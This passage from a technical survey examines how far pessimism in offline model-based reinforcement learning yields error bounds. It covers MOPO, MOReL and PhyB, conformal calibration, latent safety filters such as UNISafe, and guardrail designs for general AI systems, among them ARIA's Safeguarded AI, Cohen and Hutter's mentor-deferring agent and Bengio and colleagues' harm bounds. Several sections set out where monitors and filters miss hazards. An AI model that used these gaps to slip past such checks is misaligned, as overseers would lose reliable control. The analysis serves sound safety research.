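Ni and colleagues also tested the effect of restoring the penalty. A mild penalty left the D4RL average almost unchanged, at 80.4, and a heavy one cut it to 57.4. The effect varied widely between tasks. On the hopper's medium recording, a suitable penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8. On the four mazes where NEUBAY had any success, even the smallest penalty they tried cut the average from 43.2 to 5.0. They suggest restoring the penalty for safety-critical uses.

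### Promised values that stay below real returns

For a certificate, comparing a method's predicted performance with its policy's actual performance is more relevant than a benchmark score. Kidambi and colleagues plotted this comparison for MOReL on four robots. Lin, Wang and Zheng (2026) offer similar evidence for a more recent method, PhyB, in *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief*. PhyB draws ten models from a larger pool and ranks them by how good an outcome each predicts after the next step. It discards the five with the best predicted outcomes and averages the rest, giving more weight to those that predict worse outcomes.

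In the half-cheetah plot, PhyB's learned value followed the real return closely throughout training and stayed below it. This supports pessimism, because inflated values made the unpenalised methods fail. But the plot covers only one robot, whose episodes don't end when it falls.

Lin and colleagues have a theorem behind the plot. Suppose the true dynamics are among the ten models with probability at least $1-\delta$. On average over the draw of models, PhyB's value then exceeds the real value by at most

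$$\frac{2\delta\gamma^2 R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^3}\, d_{\max} + \frac{\tau\gamma \log k}{1-\gamma}.$$

Here $k$ is the number of models that PhyB keeps, and $\tau$ controls how evenly they share the weight. When the ten models don't include the true dynamics, $d_{\max}$ is the largest total variation distance between the true dynamics and the closest kept model.

Lin and colleagues call PhyB's value a "strict lower bound" if the ten models almost surely include the truth. But even with $\delta = 0$, the $\tau$ term remains. The true model may be the most pessimistic of the five kept models, and then averaging it with the other four gives too high a value. With their settings of $k = 5$ and $\tau = 0.33$, and with $\gamma = 0.99$, the overestimate can reach about 53 points. A half-cheetah that earns 5 points per step has a value of about 500, so a builder could subtract the 53 and still have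 a useful lower bound.

The $\delta$ term is much harder to control. For rewards within ±1 and $d_{\max} = 1$, the term stays below 2 points only if $\delta$ is about one in a million. The theorem's condition requires one of the ten networks to match the robot's dynamics exactly. Lin and colleagues argue that good data coverage and a large pool of models make this condition easy to satisfy, but a large pool of near misses doesn't satisfy it. In a deterministic simulator, even a very near miss has a total variation distance of 1 from the true dynamics, as it did for MOPO and MOReL. The plot is therefore better evidence for PhyB's lower bound than the theorem is.

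PhyB's results also show how tuning for high scores can reduce a safety margin. On the hopper's medium-expert dataset, PhyB scored 119.9 when it used five models and kept them all, but 112.6 when it kept only the five most pessimistic of twelve. The other two robots showed the same pattern. Lin and colleagues kept five of ten models on every dataset in their main comparison, but a builder who tuned for the score would have chosen less pessimism.

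### Tuning on the real system

Every one of these methods has settings that affect how cautious the policy is, and the best values can't be determined from the recording. Ni and colleagues tuned two settings for each dataset, the share of real data in training and the learning rate of the policy's memory, by running the finished policies in the true environment. They describe this as common practice, including among the methods they compare with. MOPO and MOReL had also been tuned on real returns.

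For RAVL, Sims and colleagues searched over 24 combinations of settings for each dataset: two ensemble sizes, three strengths of the term that keeps the networks different, two run lengths and two proportions of real data. They chose a run length of one step for some datasets and five for others. In the experiment with blended models, they tried five penalty weights for MOPO, from 1 to 200.

Testing 24 policies for 20 episodes each would take 480 real episodes. If a builder instead ran a single policy for 480 episodes and it never fell, the builder could conclude with 95% confidence that the policy's failure rate is below about 0.6%. This test needs no world model, ensemble or penalty. The tuning runs can't later be counted as such a test, because they are spread over many policies and the builder used the results to choose among them.

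Benchmark scores are a poor guide to rare failures. A policy that crashes in 1% of episodes has about an 82% chance of completing 20 episodes without a crash. If it earns slightly more reward than a safer policy in those 20 episodes, tuning will select it.

A penalty tuned on a task where trials are easy to run may not suit another task. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares policies trained offline with different levels of pessimism and then adapted through real trials. The most pessimistic policy did best when the task was the same as in the recording, and the most optimistic did best when the dynamics and the reward had changed. The same reversal appeared in four controlled settings. According to the paper, choosing the penalty weight for a new task requires a builder to run trials on that task and repeat the training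 for each candidate weight.

Ni and colleagues would like to replace this kind of tuning with offline tests of candidate policies on the learned models. That would avoid the real trials, but an error shared by all the models would then distort the choice of settings as well as the training.

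## What can turn an uncertainty score into a proven error bound?

Tuning a penalty until the hopper hops well doesn't show that the penalty is at least as large as the model's error. A builder who wants that guarantee has four main options: count past trials, assume a limit on how complicated the true dynamics are, carry a measured error forward through time, or calibrate a threshold on held-out data. Each can give a proven error bound, but the proof depends on an assumption that the recorded data can't confirm.

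### Counting visits

In a world with few states, a builder can estimate each transition by counting. Suppose a robot slipped in 30 of 1,000 trials of the same action in the same state. The estimated slip rate is 3%, and Hoeffding's inequality limits how far this is likely to be from the true rate. In the form that Jiang and Xie (2025) give in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, $n$ independent trials put the estimate within

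$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of the truth with probability at least $1-\delta$. At 95% confidence, the true slip rate is within 4.3 percentage points of 3%.

MOPO needs a bound on the whole distribution of next states, at every state–action pair. Zhu and colleagues' formula for the number of samples, solved for the error instead, provides one:

$$\alpha(s,a) = \sqrt{\frac{D\ln 2 + \ln(4m/\delta)}{2\,n(s,a)}}.$$

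Here $n(s,a)$ is the number of visits to the pair, and $D$, $m$ and $\delta$ are again the number of states, the number of pairs and the chance of being wrong. For the toy world with 10 states and 20 pairs, at 95% confidence, $\alpha$ is 0.27 after 100 visits and 0.027 after 10,000. A pair with no visits gets the maximum of 1. Because $\alpha$ bounds the total variation distance, $2\alpha$ is an admissible error estimator. MOPO's proof requires such an estimator, but its program doesn't have one. The visit count determines the size of the penalty, so the builder has no penalty weight to tune.

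The error bound depends on the assumption that every trial of a state-action pair is an independent draw from the same distribution. If the state doesn't include whether the floor is wet, 10,000 trials on a dry floor give a narrow interval around a slip rate that is wrong for a wet floor.

Counting also fails for the hopper, because no posture repeats exactly. Dividing each of its eleven state variables and three torques into ten bins would give $10^{14}$ cells, and a million-step recording would leave at least 99.999999% of them empty.

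Learning can take a great deal of data even in a small world. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, surveys the known sample sizes. With $S$ states, $A$ actions and episodes of $H$ steps, a learner that can explore freely needs about $SAH^3/\varepsilon^2$ episodes to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible return, ignoring constants and logarithms. For 10 states, 2 actions, 1,000 steps and a margin of 10 points, that is 200 million episodes. An offline learner needs more if its recorded data has gaps. Steier warns against applying bounds for linear models to features from an arbitrary deep network, because the features may violate the bounds' assumptions and give misleading confidence.

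Jiang and Xie also describe importance sampling, which estimates a new policy's return without a world model. It weights each recorded episode by the probability that the new policy would choose the episode's actions, divided by the probability that the old policy would. This requires knowing the old policy's action probabilities, which must be above zero for every action the new policy might take. The two policies must also be very similar, because if the new policy is at most $C$ times as likely as the old one to choose any action, the required number of episodes grows with $C^H$, where $H$ is the number of steps per episode. Over 1,000 steps, that factor is about 21,000 for $C = 1.01$ and more than $10^{41}$ for $C = 1.1$.

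### A limit on complexity

Similar postures usually lead to similar next states, so a trial of one is evidence about the other. A Gaussian process is a statistical method that uses this similarity. The builder chooses a kernel, a function that specifies how closely related the values at two inputs should be. At each input $x$, the method then returns a prediction $\mu(x)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma(x)$, which is small near the data and grows farther from them.

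This standard deviation can support a real error bound. Suppose that the data contain no noise and that the true function $f$ has a complexity of at most $B$, measured by a norm that comes with the kernel. Then, at every input,

$$|f(x)-\mu(x)| \le B\,\sigma(x).$$

With a Gaussian kernel, one noise-free data point and $B = 2$, $\sigma$ is 0.47 at half a kernel width from the point, so the error is at most $B\sigma = 0.94$. At two widths, $\sigma$ is 0.99 and the bound is 1.98, almost the same as the bound of 2 that applies with no data. If the data are noisy, a larger factor replaces $B$ and the bound holds with a chosen probability.

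Berkenkamp and colleagues used bounds of this kind in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (2017) to let a simulated pendulum learn without falling over. Their program looks for a region where an energy-like quantity falls at every step under all the dynamics that the error bound still allows. The pendulum can safely practise inside that region, and the data it collects there shrink the error bound, so the region can grow.

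The difficulty is choosing $B$. Data can't show that a value is large enough, because the true function may bend sharply between two recorded points. They can only rule out values that are too small, since any function through the points has at least a certain complexity. For example, the motor that stops responding above command 1 has a corner in its response at 1. The bell-shaped kernel allows only infinitely smooth functions, so no finite $B$ is correct, and a recording of commands between −1 and 1 would not reveal this. Rougher kernels allow corners, but their uncertainty falls more slowly as data accumulate. No continuous kernel allows a jump, such as the one when a foot catches the floor. Steier's list of the field's open problems includes guarantees for kernel methods under conditions that a builder can verify from data.

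### Carrying a measured error forward

Engineers can also verify a controller against a neural-network model of the plant (the system under control). A verification program starts from a set of possible states, computes a region that must contain every possible next state, and repeats this for each later step. If the region never touches an unsafe state, the controller is safe in the model. To extend the result to the real system, the program enlarges the region at each step by the model's measured error. The proof assumes that the real error never exceeds the measured one.

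The enlargement compounds in the same way as the error in the hopper's tilt. If each step adds up to 0.01 and multiplies the existing error by up to 1.1, the total after 50 steps is at most

$$0.01 \times \frac{1.1^{50}-1}{1.1-1} \approx 11.6.$$

If the unit is metres, an error of one centimetre per step has grown into a region that extends more than eleven metres in each direction. But if feedback shrinks the existing error to 0.9 of its size at each step, the total never exceeds $0.01/(1-0.9) = 0.1$ metres. So feedback can matter more than a modest improvement in the model.

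*Pixels to Proofs* (Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to robots that work from camera images. One network compresses each image into a latent state, a list of numbers that describes the scene, and another predicts the next latent state. Their program optimises a planned path and a feedback controller together. It also computes a tube around the path that should contain the true latent state as long as each one-step error stays within its measured limit. The whole tube must avoid the obstacles and stay in the region the calibration data cover.

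In a simulated task where two arms move a rope past an obstacle, the method avoided the obstacle in all 35 runs. A version with the obstacle constraint but no tube avoided it in 69% of runs, and one with no constraint in 54%. In a task where a gripper had to keep a cube below a height limit, the safety rates for the three versions, in the same order, were 94%, 31% and 0%. These are large improvements, but 35 runs without a failure by themselves show only that the failure rate is below about 8%, at 95% confidence.

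The program sizes its error limits along the planned path, but the theorem behind the tube requires them to also cover the errors at the states the robot actually reaches. The tube also relies on a linear approximation of the model around the path.

The safety tests took place in simulation, so they measured the gap between the network and the simulator but not the gap between the simulator and reality. Nath and colleagues ran a rope task on real arms, but with the planner without tubes. To certify the real arms, a builder would have to measure the one-step errors on real transitions.

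### Conformal prediction

Nath and colleagues set their error limits by conformal prediction, which turns held-out examples into a threshold with a known failure rate. The builder first fixes a score, such as the size of the model's one-step error, and computes it for $n$ held-out examples. The threshold for an error rate of $\delta$ is the score in place

$$\lceil (n+1)(1-\delta) \rceil$$

when the scores are in order from smallest to largest. With 99 examples and $\delta = 0.05$, it is the 95th smallest score. A new example then exceeds the threshold with probability at most 5%.

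The proof uses only the ranks of the scores, so it doesn't require an accurate model or bell-shaped errors. Suppose the new example comes from the same source as the $n$ others and is exchangeable with them, meaning that their order carries no information. Its score is then equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ places in the combined ranking, so the chance that it is larger than all the others is $1/(n+1)$.

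The same argument sets a minimum amount of data. If $\delta$ is below $1/(n+1)$, the formula gives a place beyond the last calibration score, so no finite threshold can guarantee that error rate. Guaranteeing an error rate of one in a thousand therefore takes at least 999 calibration examples, however good the model is. Thirty examples can't guarantee a rate below about 3.2%.

Even with 999 examples, the rate of one in a thousand is an average over the calibration sets the builder might have drawn. About one set in twenty gives a threshold that new examples exceed more than 0.3% of the time. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%, a builder who uses the largest score as the threshold needs 2,995 independent examples.

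Successive steps of one episode resemble each other, so they don't count as independent examples. A builder can treat each episode as one example and score it by its largest error. A million-step recording contains only about a thousand full-length hopper episodes, so calibrating a bound to fail in at most one episode in a thousand would leave almost none for training.

Nath and colleagues calibrate on single transitions and divide the permitted error rate equally among the steps. A 5% limit over 50 steps becomes one in a thousand per step, which again takes 999 calibration transitions. The hopper's limit of one in a million per step would take 999,999.

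Nath and colleagues' theorem assumes that each transition in use is exchangeable with the calibration transitions. This is a strong assumption because a planner chooses actions for their predicted results, while the calibration data come from other behaviour. They try to make it more plausible by calibrating on varied, randomised runs and by keeping the plan inside the calibrated region. Neither step guarantees that the errors along an optimised plan are typical of the calibration errors.

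The guarantee also covers only the quantity that the builder chose as the score. Calibrating the model's error limits how often that error is large. If the builder calibrates ensemble disagreement instead, the guarantee limits how often the disagreement is large but does not bound the error.

### UNISafe

*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) calibrates disagreement in a system called UNISafe. UNISafe is a safety filter, a program that checks each action a policy or human operator proposes and replaces the dangerous ones. It works on the latent states of a world model trained on camera images. A classifier trained on labelled failures assigns each latent state $z$ a margin $\ell(z)$, which is negative if the robot has failed.

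An earlier filter, LatentSafe, uses this margin alone and is vulnerable to the model's mistakes. Seo and colleagues give the example of a simulated car, where the model's training data contain no trips into a hazardous zone. If the car drives into the zone, the model predicts that it will jump to a safe place on the other side, so LatentSafe would rate the trip as safe.

UNISafe adds an ensemble of five or ten small networks, each of which predicts a bell curve for the next latent state from the current one and the action. The uncertainty score $u$ is the spread of the combined prediction minus the average spread of the individual predictions, where spread is measured by a form of entropy. The subtraction removes the randomness that all the networks predict and leaves their disagreement.

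Conformal prediction then sets a threshold $\epsilon$ on $u$. For one of their tasks, Seo and colleagues held out 100 trajectories and found, for each one, the level of $u$ that 5% of its transitions exceed. They set $\epsilon$ to the 96th smallest of these levels. With probability at least 95%, a new trajectory of the same kind has no more than 5% of its transitions above $\epsilon$.

Any transition above the threshold counts as a failure, so the combined margin is

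$$\tilde\ell = \min\{\ell(z),\ \kappa(\epsilon-u)\},$$

where $\kappa$ is a positive constant. So far this resembles MOReL, with its hard boundary between known and unknown. The next step is reachability analysis, which works out whether the robot can still avoid failure. It assigns each latent state the value

$$V(z) = \min\{\tilde\ell,\ \max_a V(z')\},$$

where $z'$ is the predicted next state after action $a$. $V$ is the worst margin that the robot will meet from now on if it takes the safest possible actions. A negative value means that, according to the model, failure is now unavoidable. UNISafe learns $V$ by reinforcement learning inside the world model, with a discount factor close to 1.

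This gives the filter a monitor and a fallback. The monitor checks the value of the state the proposed action would lead to. If that value is too low, the fallback chooses the action with the highest value instead. MOReL's HALT state exists only in the model, but this fallback can steer a real robot away before it reaches the boundary. In an extended version, the robot stops and asks for help if even the fallback's action has an uncertainty above the threshold.

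### What the threshold guarantees

The conformal guarantee limits how often UNISafe flags familiar transitions, but not how often it misses unfamiliar ones. Seo and colleagues state that the guarantee applies only to in-distribution data, since they had no labelled out-of-distribution examples to calibrate on.

The guarantee can hold even when the score is useless. Suppose a random-number generator produces $u$, and the builder sets the threshold so that 5% of familiar transitions exceed it. The guarantee holds exactly, but the filter misses 95% of unfamiliar transitions.

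Seo and colleagues add that a transition scoring above the threshold can reliably be treated as unfamiliar, because scores that high are rare on familiar data. Whether this is true depends on how common unfamiliar transitions are. If one transition in a thousand is unfamiliar, and the filter flags all of those along with 5% of the familiar ones, only about 2% of the flagged transitions are unfamiliar.

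Their experiments with the simulated car show that the conformal guarantee can hold even when the filter misses most unsafe states. Because they knew the car's true dynamics, they could compute which states were unsafe. In a test where the training data contained no failures, the calibrated filter correctly identified 95% of the unsafe states and 93% of the safe ones. Raising the threshold by 0.3 cut the share of unsafe states identified to 43%. The guarantee would still hold at the higher threshold, because a higher threshold flags even fewer familiar transitions. The good result at the calibrated threshold is evidence that the ensemble worked well on this task, but it doesn't follow from the theorem.

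UNISafe did well as an engineering method. In a second test with the car, the training data contained 1,000 cautious trajectories and 50 random ones. LatentSafe misclassified 30% of the unsafe states as safe, and UNISafe misclassified 5%. From 181 difficult starting positions, UNISafe kept the car safe 82% of the time and LatentSafe 63%. From about 10,000 starting positions, most of them easier, UNISafe kept it safe 97% of the time and LatentSafe 98%, so the extra caution brought no overall gain there.

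In a harder simulation, a robot arm had to pull the middle block from a stack of three without dropping the top one. The table gives the results over 1,000 random starts. "Total uncertainty" is a version of UNISafe whose score doesn't separate the ensemble's disagreement from randomness in the world.

| Filter | Succeeded | Failed | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| LatentSafe | 68% | 30% | 1% |
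| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% |
| UNISafe, total uncertainty | 54% | 18% | 28% |

UNISafe halved the failure rate of the unfiltered policy. But one run in five still failed with a threshold calibrated at the 95% level, so that level is not the probability that the robot is safe.

The last experiment used a real robot arm to pull blocks from a Jenga tower. Seo and colleagues trained the model on 720 recorded attempts, including 90 failures. They then replayed the actions from 50 attempts that had ended in a collapse, with each filter free to intervene. The tower fell in 8% of the replays with UNISafe and in 82% with LatentSafe. Because they had only 30 calibration trajectories for setting the threshold, they chose a looser level of 90%.

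The guarantee covers only the detector, not the whole filter. The method relies on the robot starting in a familiar, safe state and on nothing unexpected disturbing it. The model can also be wrong about a transition that the detector correctly classifies as familiar.

### Which successors bound the misses?

UNISafe relies on disagreement being high when the model is wrong, and later work has found cases where it isn't. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) tested ensembles on the type of image-based world model that UNISafe uses, with four simulated robots. Disagreement tracked the uncertainty of a single step well. But over runs of 50 steps, it could fall as the error grew, because the predicted states drifted back towards familiar ones. This is the finding that Vakalis cited. If the familiar states also had high rewards, the model overestimated the return. Models that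 predict positions and velocities directly, like the hopper's, tended to become unstable instead, and their disagreement rose. Berger and colleagues caution that their plots of the drift towards familiar states are qualitative.

The drift matters because UNISafe learns its monitor from simulated runs of up to 30 steps. The ensemble may flag the step where a run leaves the training data, but if it misses that step, it may not flag any later ones either.

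*When World Models Lie* tested UNISafe on a simulated car that crossed a slippery patch, where it travelled 1.5 times as fast as in training. UNISafe's score stayed below its threshold until the car crashed. The paper's alternative filter compares each prediction with the next camera image and becomes more cautious when the two differ. It uses the lowest safety value from a set of latent states around each predicted state. The set's radius is determined by adaptive conformal inference, a version of conformal prediction that updates its threshold during use.

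*When World Models Lie* reports a test in which a real robot arm emptied a dustpan into a bin. The new filter rescued many attempts that would have failed because of delayed camera images, twice as many as the best earlier filter. In a simulated task with similar disruptions, UNISafe had the lowest failure rate, but the arm often stalled.

The new filter's theorem limits the share of steps on which the model's prediction error exceeds the radius, which is closer to what a certificate needs. With the settings for the simulated arm, the limit is 30% plus $17/T$ for a run of $T$ steps, and it holds with probability 95%. Over 100 steps, the error may exceed the radius on up to 47, and the theorem doesn't rule out a crash on one of those. The paper describes its method as reactive and claims no formal safety guarantee.

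*Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) keeps UNISafe's uncertainty term and adds a learned disturbance that shifts the predicted next state, so the filter can train against a range of plausible outcomes instead of a single forecast. The disturbance changes only the random part of the prediction, so the range still depends on the learned model.

Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, bound the share of hazards a filter misses by calibrating on hazards instead of familiar transitions. In their simulation, a ball rolls through a maze with one randomly placed block. A hazard is an action that makes the ball hit a wall or the block, either at once or while braking afterwards. A classifier gives each action a danger score, and the filter replaces any action at or above the threshold with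 braking. To keep misses to at most 2% of hazards, they took one hazard from each of 598 episodes and set the threshold at the 11th smallest danger score among them.

The minimum number of examples is the same as before, but each example must now be a hazard. Bounding the miss rate at 2% takes at least 49 hazards, and bounding it at 0.1% takes at least 999. For the hopper, that could mean 999 falls, each from a separate episode. A simulator can produce these falls easily, but the bound then covers only falls in the simulator.

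Mootz and colleagues compared three sources for the latent state: an ordinary world model, a world model also trained to predict hazards, and a separate network trained only on the hazard labels.

| Latent state from | Hazards accepted | Block hazards accepted | Safe actions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 1.8% | 15.3% | 30.2% |
| World model trained with hazard labels | 2.1% | 11.6% | 31.8% |
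| Separate safety network | 2.1% | 2.9% | 16.1% |

All three filters accepted about 2% of hazards, as the theorem predicts. But the filter on the ordinary world model accepted 15.3% of the hazards that the block caused. The model's latent state contained almost no information about the block, although the block was visible in the images. Mootz and colleagues confirmed this with 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same action was safe in one scene and a hazard in the other. The filter gave the same answer for both scenes in every pair.

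This is consistent with the bound, which covers the average over hazards like those in the calibration set. Few of those hazards can have involved the block, so a high miss rate on block hazards barely moved the average. If the ball were later placed in a maze with more blocks, the filter's overall miss rate could rise far above 2%.

A stricter limit on misses also makes the filters reject more safe actions. At a miss rate of 0.2%, the filter built on the ordinary world model rejected 67% of safe actions, and the one built on the separate safety network rejected 28%.

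The calibration hazards came from random actions, and Mootz and colleagues leave the extension to a planner's actions for future work. When they tried the filters with a planner, 37% of episodes without a filter ended against a wall and 11% against the block. With the filter on the separate safety network, the figures were 6% and 1%. The theorem also covers only one action at a time. Over the maximum of 60 actions in an episode, a 2% limit per action adds up to 120%, which doesn't constrain the total risk.

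Nath and colleagues calibrate their obstacle classifier similarly, on images that show a violated constraint. They make these images by placing objects in forbidden positions in the simulator, so no robot has to crash. Their threshold therefore also limits missed violations for obstacles and positions like the ones they rendered.

Neither method bounds the misses UNISafe was meant to prevent, which involve hazards absent from the training data. Conformal prediction could bound them only with a sample of such hazards drawn from the same source as future ones. A builder can stage collisions with walls and blocks, but can't draw a representative sample of hazards nobody has thought of.

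## Can pessimism over many hypotheses bound the harm done by a general AI system?

A builder can guard against hazards that nobody has thought of by having a computer consider many hypotheses about how the world works, including some in which an untried action ends badly. The system may take an action only if it is acceptable under every hypothesis that is still plausible. This resembles MOReL's pessimism, but it sorts hypotheses into plausible and implausible rather than states into known and unknown. It doesn't need a fixed list of state variables like the hopper's eleven numbers, so of all the versions of pessimism it has the best chance of covering a general AI system.

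### A world model, a specification and a verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out a general framework in which an AI system is guaranteed safe if it comes with a quantitative guarantee built from three components. A world model describes how the system's outputs affect the world. A safety specification is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or bounds the probability that it does. For the hopper, the three components would be the learned dynamics, the limit on falls and the calculation that bounds the probability of failure.

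The world model is pessimistic by definition. It should cover every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, include too many possibilities rather than too few.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade world models from 0 to 5 by how much safety each kind would provide. Level 1 is a trained black-box simulator, which is what MOPO and MOReL use. At level 2, a learned system generates causal models, and its builders check whether it assigns enough probability to models from the scientific literature. At level 3, human experts fully audit the models, and at level 4, someone has proved that the models are sound simplifications of the laws of physics. Level 5 has no world model, because the specification holds in every possible world.

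For a model learned from data, the paper proposes Bayesian induction, because many machine learning methods are confidently wrong in new situations. The system keeps a probability for each of many theories and updates these probabilities as data arrive. Exact updating takes too much computation, so the paper suggests two approximations. One trains a neural network to generate theories in proportion to their probability. The other keeps a large population of candidate theories and reweights them with each new observation. Both should approach the right probabilities as computing power grows, and the builder could keep training during use or estimate the remaining error by sampling. But this guarantee applies only in the limit, so it gives no figure for the error after a given amount of computation.

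Some uncertainty can't sensibly be given probabilities. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and understandable, so they propose listing what a person might do and requiring the verifier to check every case. Suppose a delivery robot has a known chance of slipping, and a pedestrian may wait, step back or step forward. The verifier averages over the slips to get a collision probability for each of the pedestrian's choices. If these are 0.001, 0.004 and 0.03, it reports the highest, 0.03, because the choices have no probabilities with which to average them.

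Error still grows with time in this framework. In a footnote, the paper assumes that the world model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ per step, a bound that someone still has to supply. A policy proved safe in the model for $n$ steps is then safe in reality with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$, which shrinks with time like the guarantee from MOReL's proof.

### The Safeguarded AI programme in 2026

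Safeguarded AI may be the largest publicly announced attempt to build such tools. The £59 million programme, run by the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder, began in 2024 with Dalrymple as its director. It originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so to build agreement that powerful AI should act on the world only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs. In April 2025, the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reported that nine teams would work on guarantees for particular fields. One of the Oxford projects aimed to coordinate millions of electric cars, heat pumps and batteries on the power grid.

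The programme has since changed course. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains why it stopped choosing a team to develop the machine learning for the gatekeeper workflow. Dalrymple had expected to pick none of the applicants, because general AI models were improving so fast that they would soon have many of the needed abilities. Ammann, who has taken over as director, adds in the programme's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The £18 million set aside for the machine learning work now funds more work on tools for modelling and proof. The programme's web page, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, says that applications will concentrate on cybersecurity and that a planned second round of projects on physical systems will not go ahead. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

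The goal for the modelling tools has not changed. Ammann wants a common mathematical language that can describe software, machinery and neural networks together, and that can express uncertainty both with probabilities (Bayesian) and without them (Knightian). But the things to be certified are now mainly products of AI systems, such as firewall code, and the rules of a programming language already define exactly what most code does. A proof about a firewall therefore depends much less on a learned model than a proof about an AI agent running a business would.

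### Respecting precedent

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, prove a safety result for an idealised agent. At each step the agent acts, then receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. What happens next may depend on the whole history, so the world needn't be Markov. The agent starts with a finite or countably infinite list of world models, gives each a prior weight above zero, and updates the weights by Bayes' rule. The theorem assumes that the true world, $\mu$, is on the list.

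To choose its set of plausible models, the agent ranks them by current weight and takes them from the top until their total exceeds a fraction $\beta$. It then follows the policy with the best worst case over that set:

$$\pi^\beta = \arg\max_\pi \min_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}^\beta} V_\nu^\pi.$$

Here $V_\nu^\pi$ is the value of policy $\pi$ in model $\nu$, and $\mathcal{M}^\beta$ is the set of plausible models. An agent with $\beta = 0.95$ ignores the least likely models, which together hold less than 5% of the weight.

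An agent this cautious could easily get stuck, so it can hand any step over to a mentor, either a person or a policy that people already trust. It always defers when its best option has a worst-case value of zero. It also defers at random, more often when the mentor seems likely to get much more reward. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and that the probability of asking for help falls to zero.

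Their safety theorem concerns events that have never happened. Let $E$ be such an event, for example the deletion of a company's backups. The designers don't have to describe $E$ or even think of it, but a program must be able to recognise it within certain limits on time and memory. The probability that the agent never causes $E$ for the first time is then at least

$$1 - \frac{1-\beta}{c_E\, w(\mu)},$$

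where $w(\mu)$ is the prior weight of the true world. To explain $c_E$, the proof introduces another world model, $\mu_E$, which is identical to the true world until $E$ happens and then gives zero reward for ever. The constant $c_E$ is the prior weight of $\mu_E$ divided by that of $\mu$.

As long as $E$ has not happened, the two models make the same predictions, so evidence cannot favour either. Evidence also rarely strongly disfavours the true model, because the true world generates it. If $\beta$ is close enough to 1, $\mu_E$ therefore stays in the plausible set with high probability. An action that causes $E$ then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent either chooses another action or defers to the mentor.

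In effect, $\mu_E$ is a model of the real world with an added HALT state. MOReL's builder has to decide where the unknown begins and attach HALT there. Cohen and Hutter's agent doesn't need to detect the unknown, because for each event in the class, its list already includes a model that enters HALT after that event.

$\beta$ must be extremely close to 1 for the guarantee to be strong. Suppose the true world has a weight of 0.01, and $\mu_E$ is initially a million times less plausible. A 99% guarantee then requires $1-\beta$ to be at most $10^{-10}$, so the agent must consider world models that hold all but one ten-billionth of its probability. Letting the mentor act for a long time first can help by raising the true world's weight, but it can't raise $c_E$, because the ratio between the weights of $\mu_E$ and the true world stays fixed until $E$ happens.

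The theorem also covers good events as well as bad ones. The first synthesis of a useful new drug is as unprecedented as the first deletion of the backups, and an agent that is pessimistic enough will leave both to the mentor. If the mentor makes the drug and rewards continue, the evidence refutes the model in which that was a disaster, and the agent may then make the drug itself. Likewise, once the mentor has deleted the backups, the theorem no longer protects against the agent deleting them again.

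### A limit on the probability of harm

Average reward was a poor guide to rare disasters in MOPO and MOReL. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) therefore leaves out reward and bounds the probability of harm directly. The bound is meant for a guardrail, a program that checks each action an AI system proposes and rejects it if the probability of harm may be too high. Each theory about the world gives a probability of harm for the proposed action. The problem is to bound the probability under the true theory without knowing which theory is true.

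Bengio and colleagues consider observations drawn independently from one fixed distribution. Their rule multiplies each theory's current probability by the probability of harm it predicts, then selects the theory with the highest product. They prove that, after enough observations, this theory predicts at least as high a probability of harm as the true one. The theorem gives no bound on how many observations are enough. An agent's observations also aren't independent draws from a fixed distribution, because its changing behaviour affects what it observes.

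Their second result drops that assumption. Rank the theories from the most to the least probable given the data. Keep a theory if its probability is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined probability of itself and all the theories above it. Suppose the true theory is on the list with prior probability $P(\tau^*)$, and the builder chooses

$$\alpha < \delta\, P(\tau^*).$$

With probability at least $1-\delta$, the true theory then stays in the kept set at every step, so the highest harm probability assigned by any theory in that set is an upper bound on the real one.

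The proof again relies on the fact that misleading evidence is rare. Unrepresentative data can lower the true theory's probability, but the chance that this probability ever drops below $\delta$ times its starting value is at most $\delta$. Since the theories' probabilities sum to 1, a theory with a probability above $\alpha$ always passes the test.

One improvement over MOReL's failure bound is that $\delta$ counts only once for the system's whole lifetime, while MOReL's model error adds up over the steps. The risk from the accepted actions still adds up.

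### One program, three theories

Suppose an AI agent asks to run a program on a company's servers, and the guardrail rejects anything with more than a 1% probability of damaging data. Three theories about the program start out equally likely. Under the first, it is an ordinary script with a 0.1% probability of damaging data. Under the second, it sometimes clashes with other software, which raises that probability to 0.2%. Under the third, it has a hidden flaw that raises it to 20%. After some tests, the theories have probabilities of 70%, 27% and 3%.

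A guardrail that averaged over the theories would estimate the probability of harm as

$$0.70 \times 0.001 + 0.27 \times 0.002 + 0.03 \times 0.2 \approx 0.007,$$

and would allow the program. For the pessimistic guardrail, the answer depends on $\alpha$.

| Cut-off $\alpha$ | Theories kept | Highest harm probability | Decision | Confidence that the bound holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | First | 0.001 | Allow | Just under 10% |
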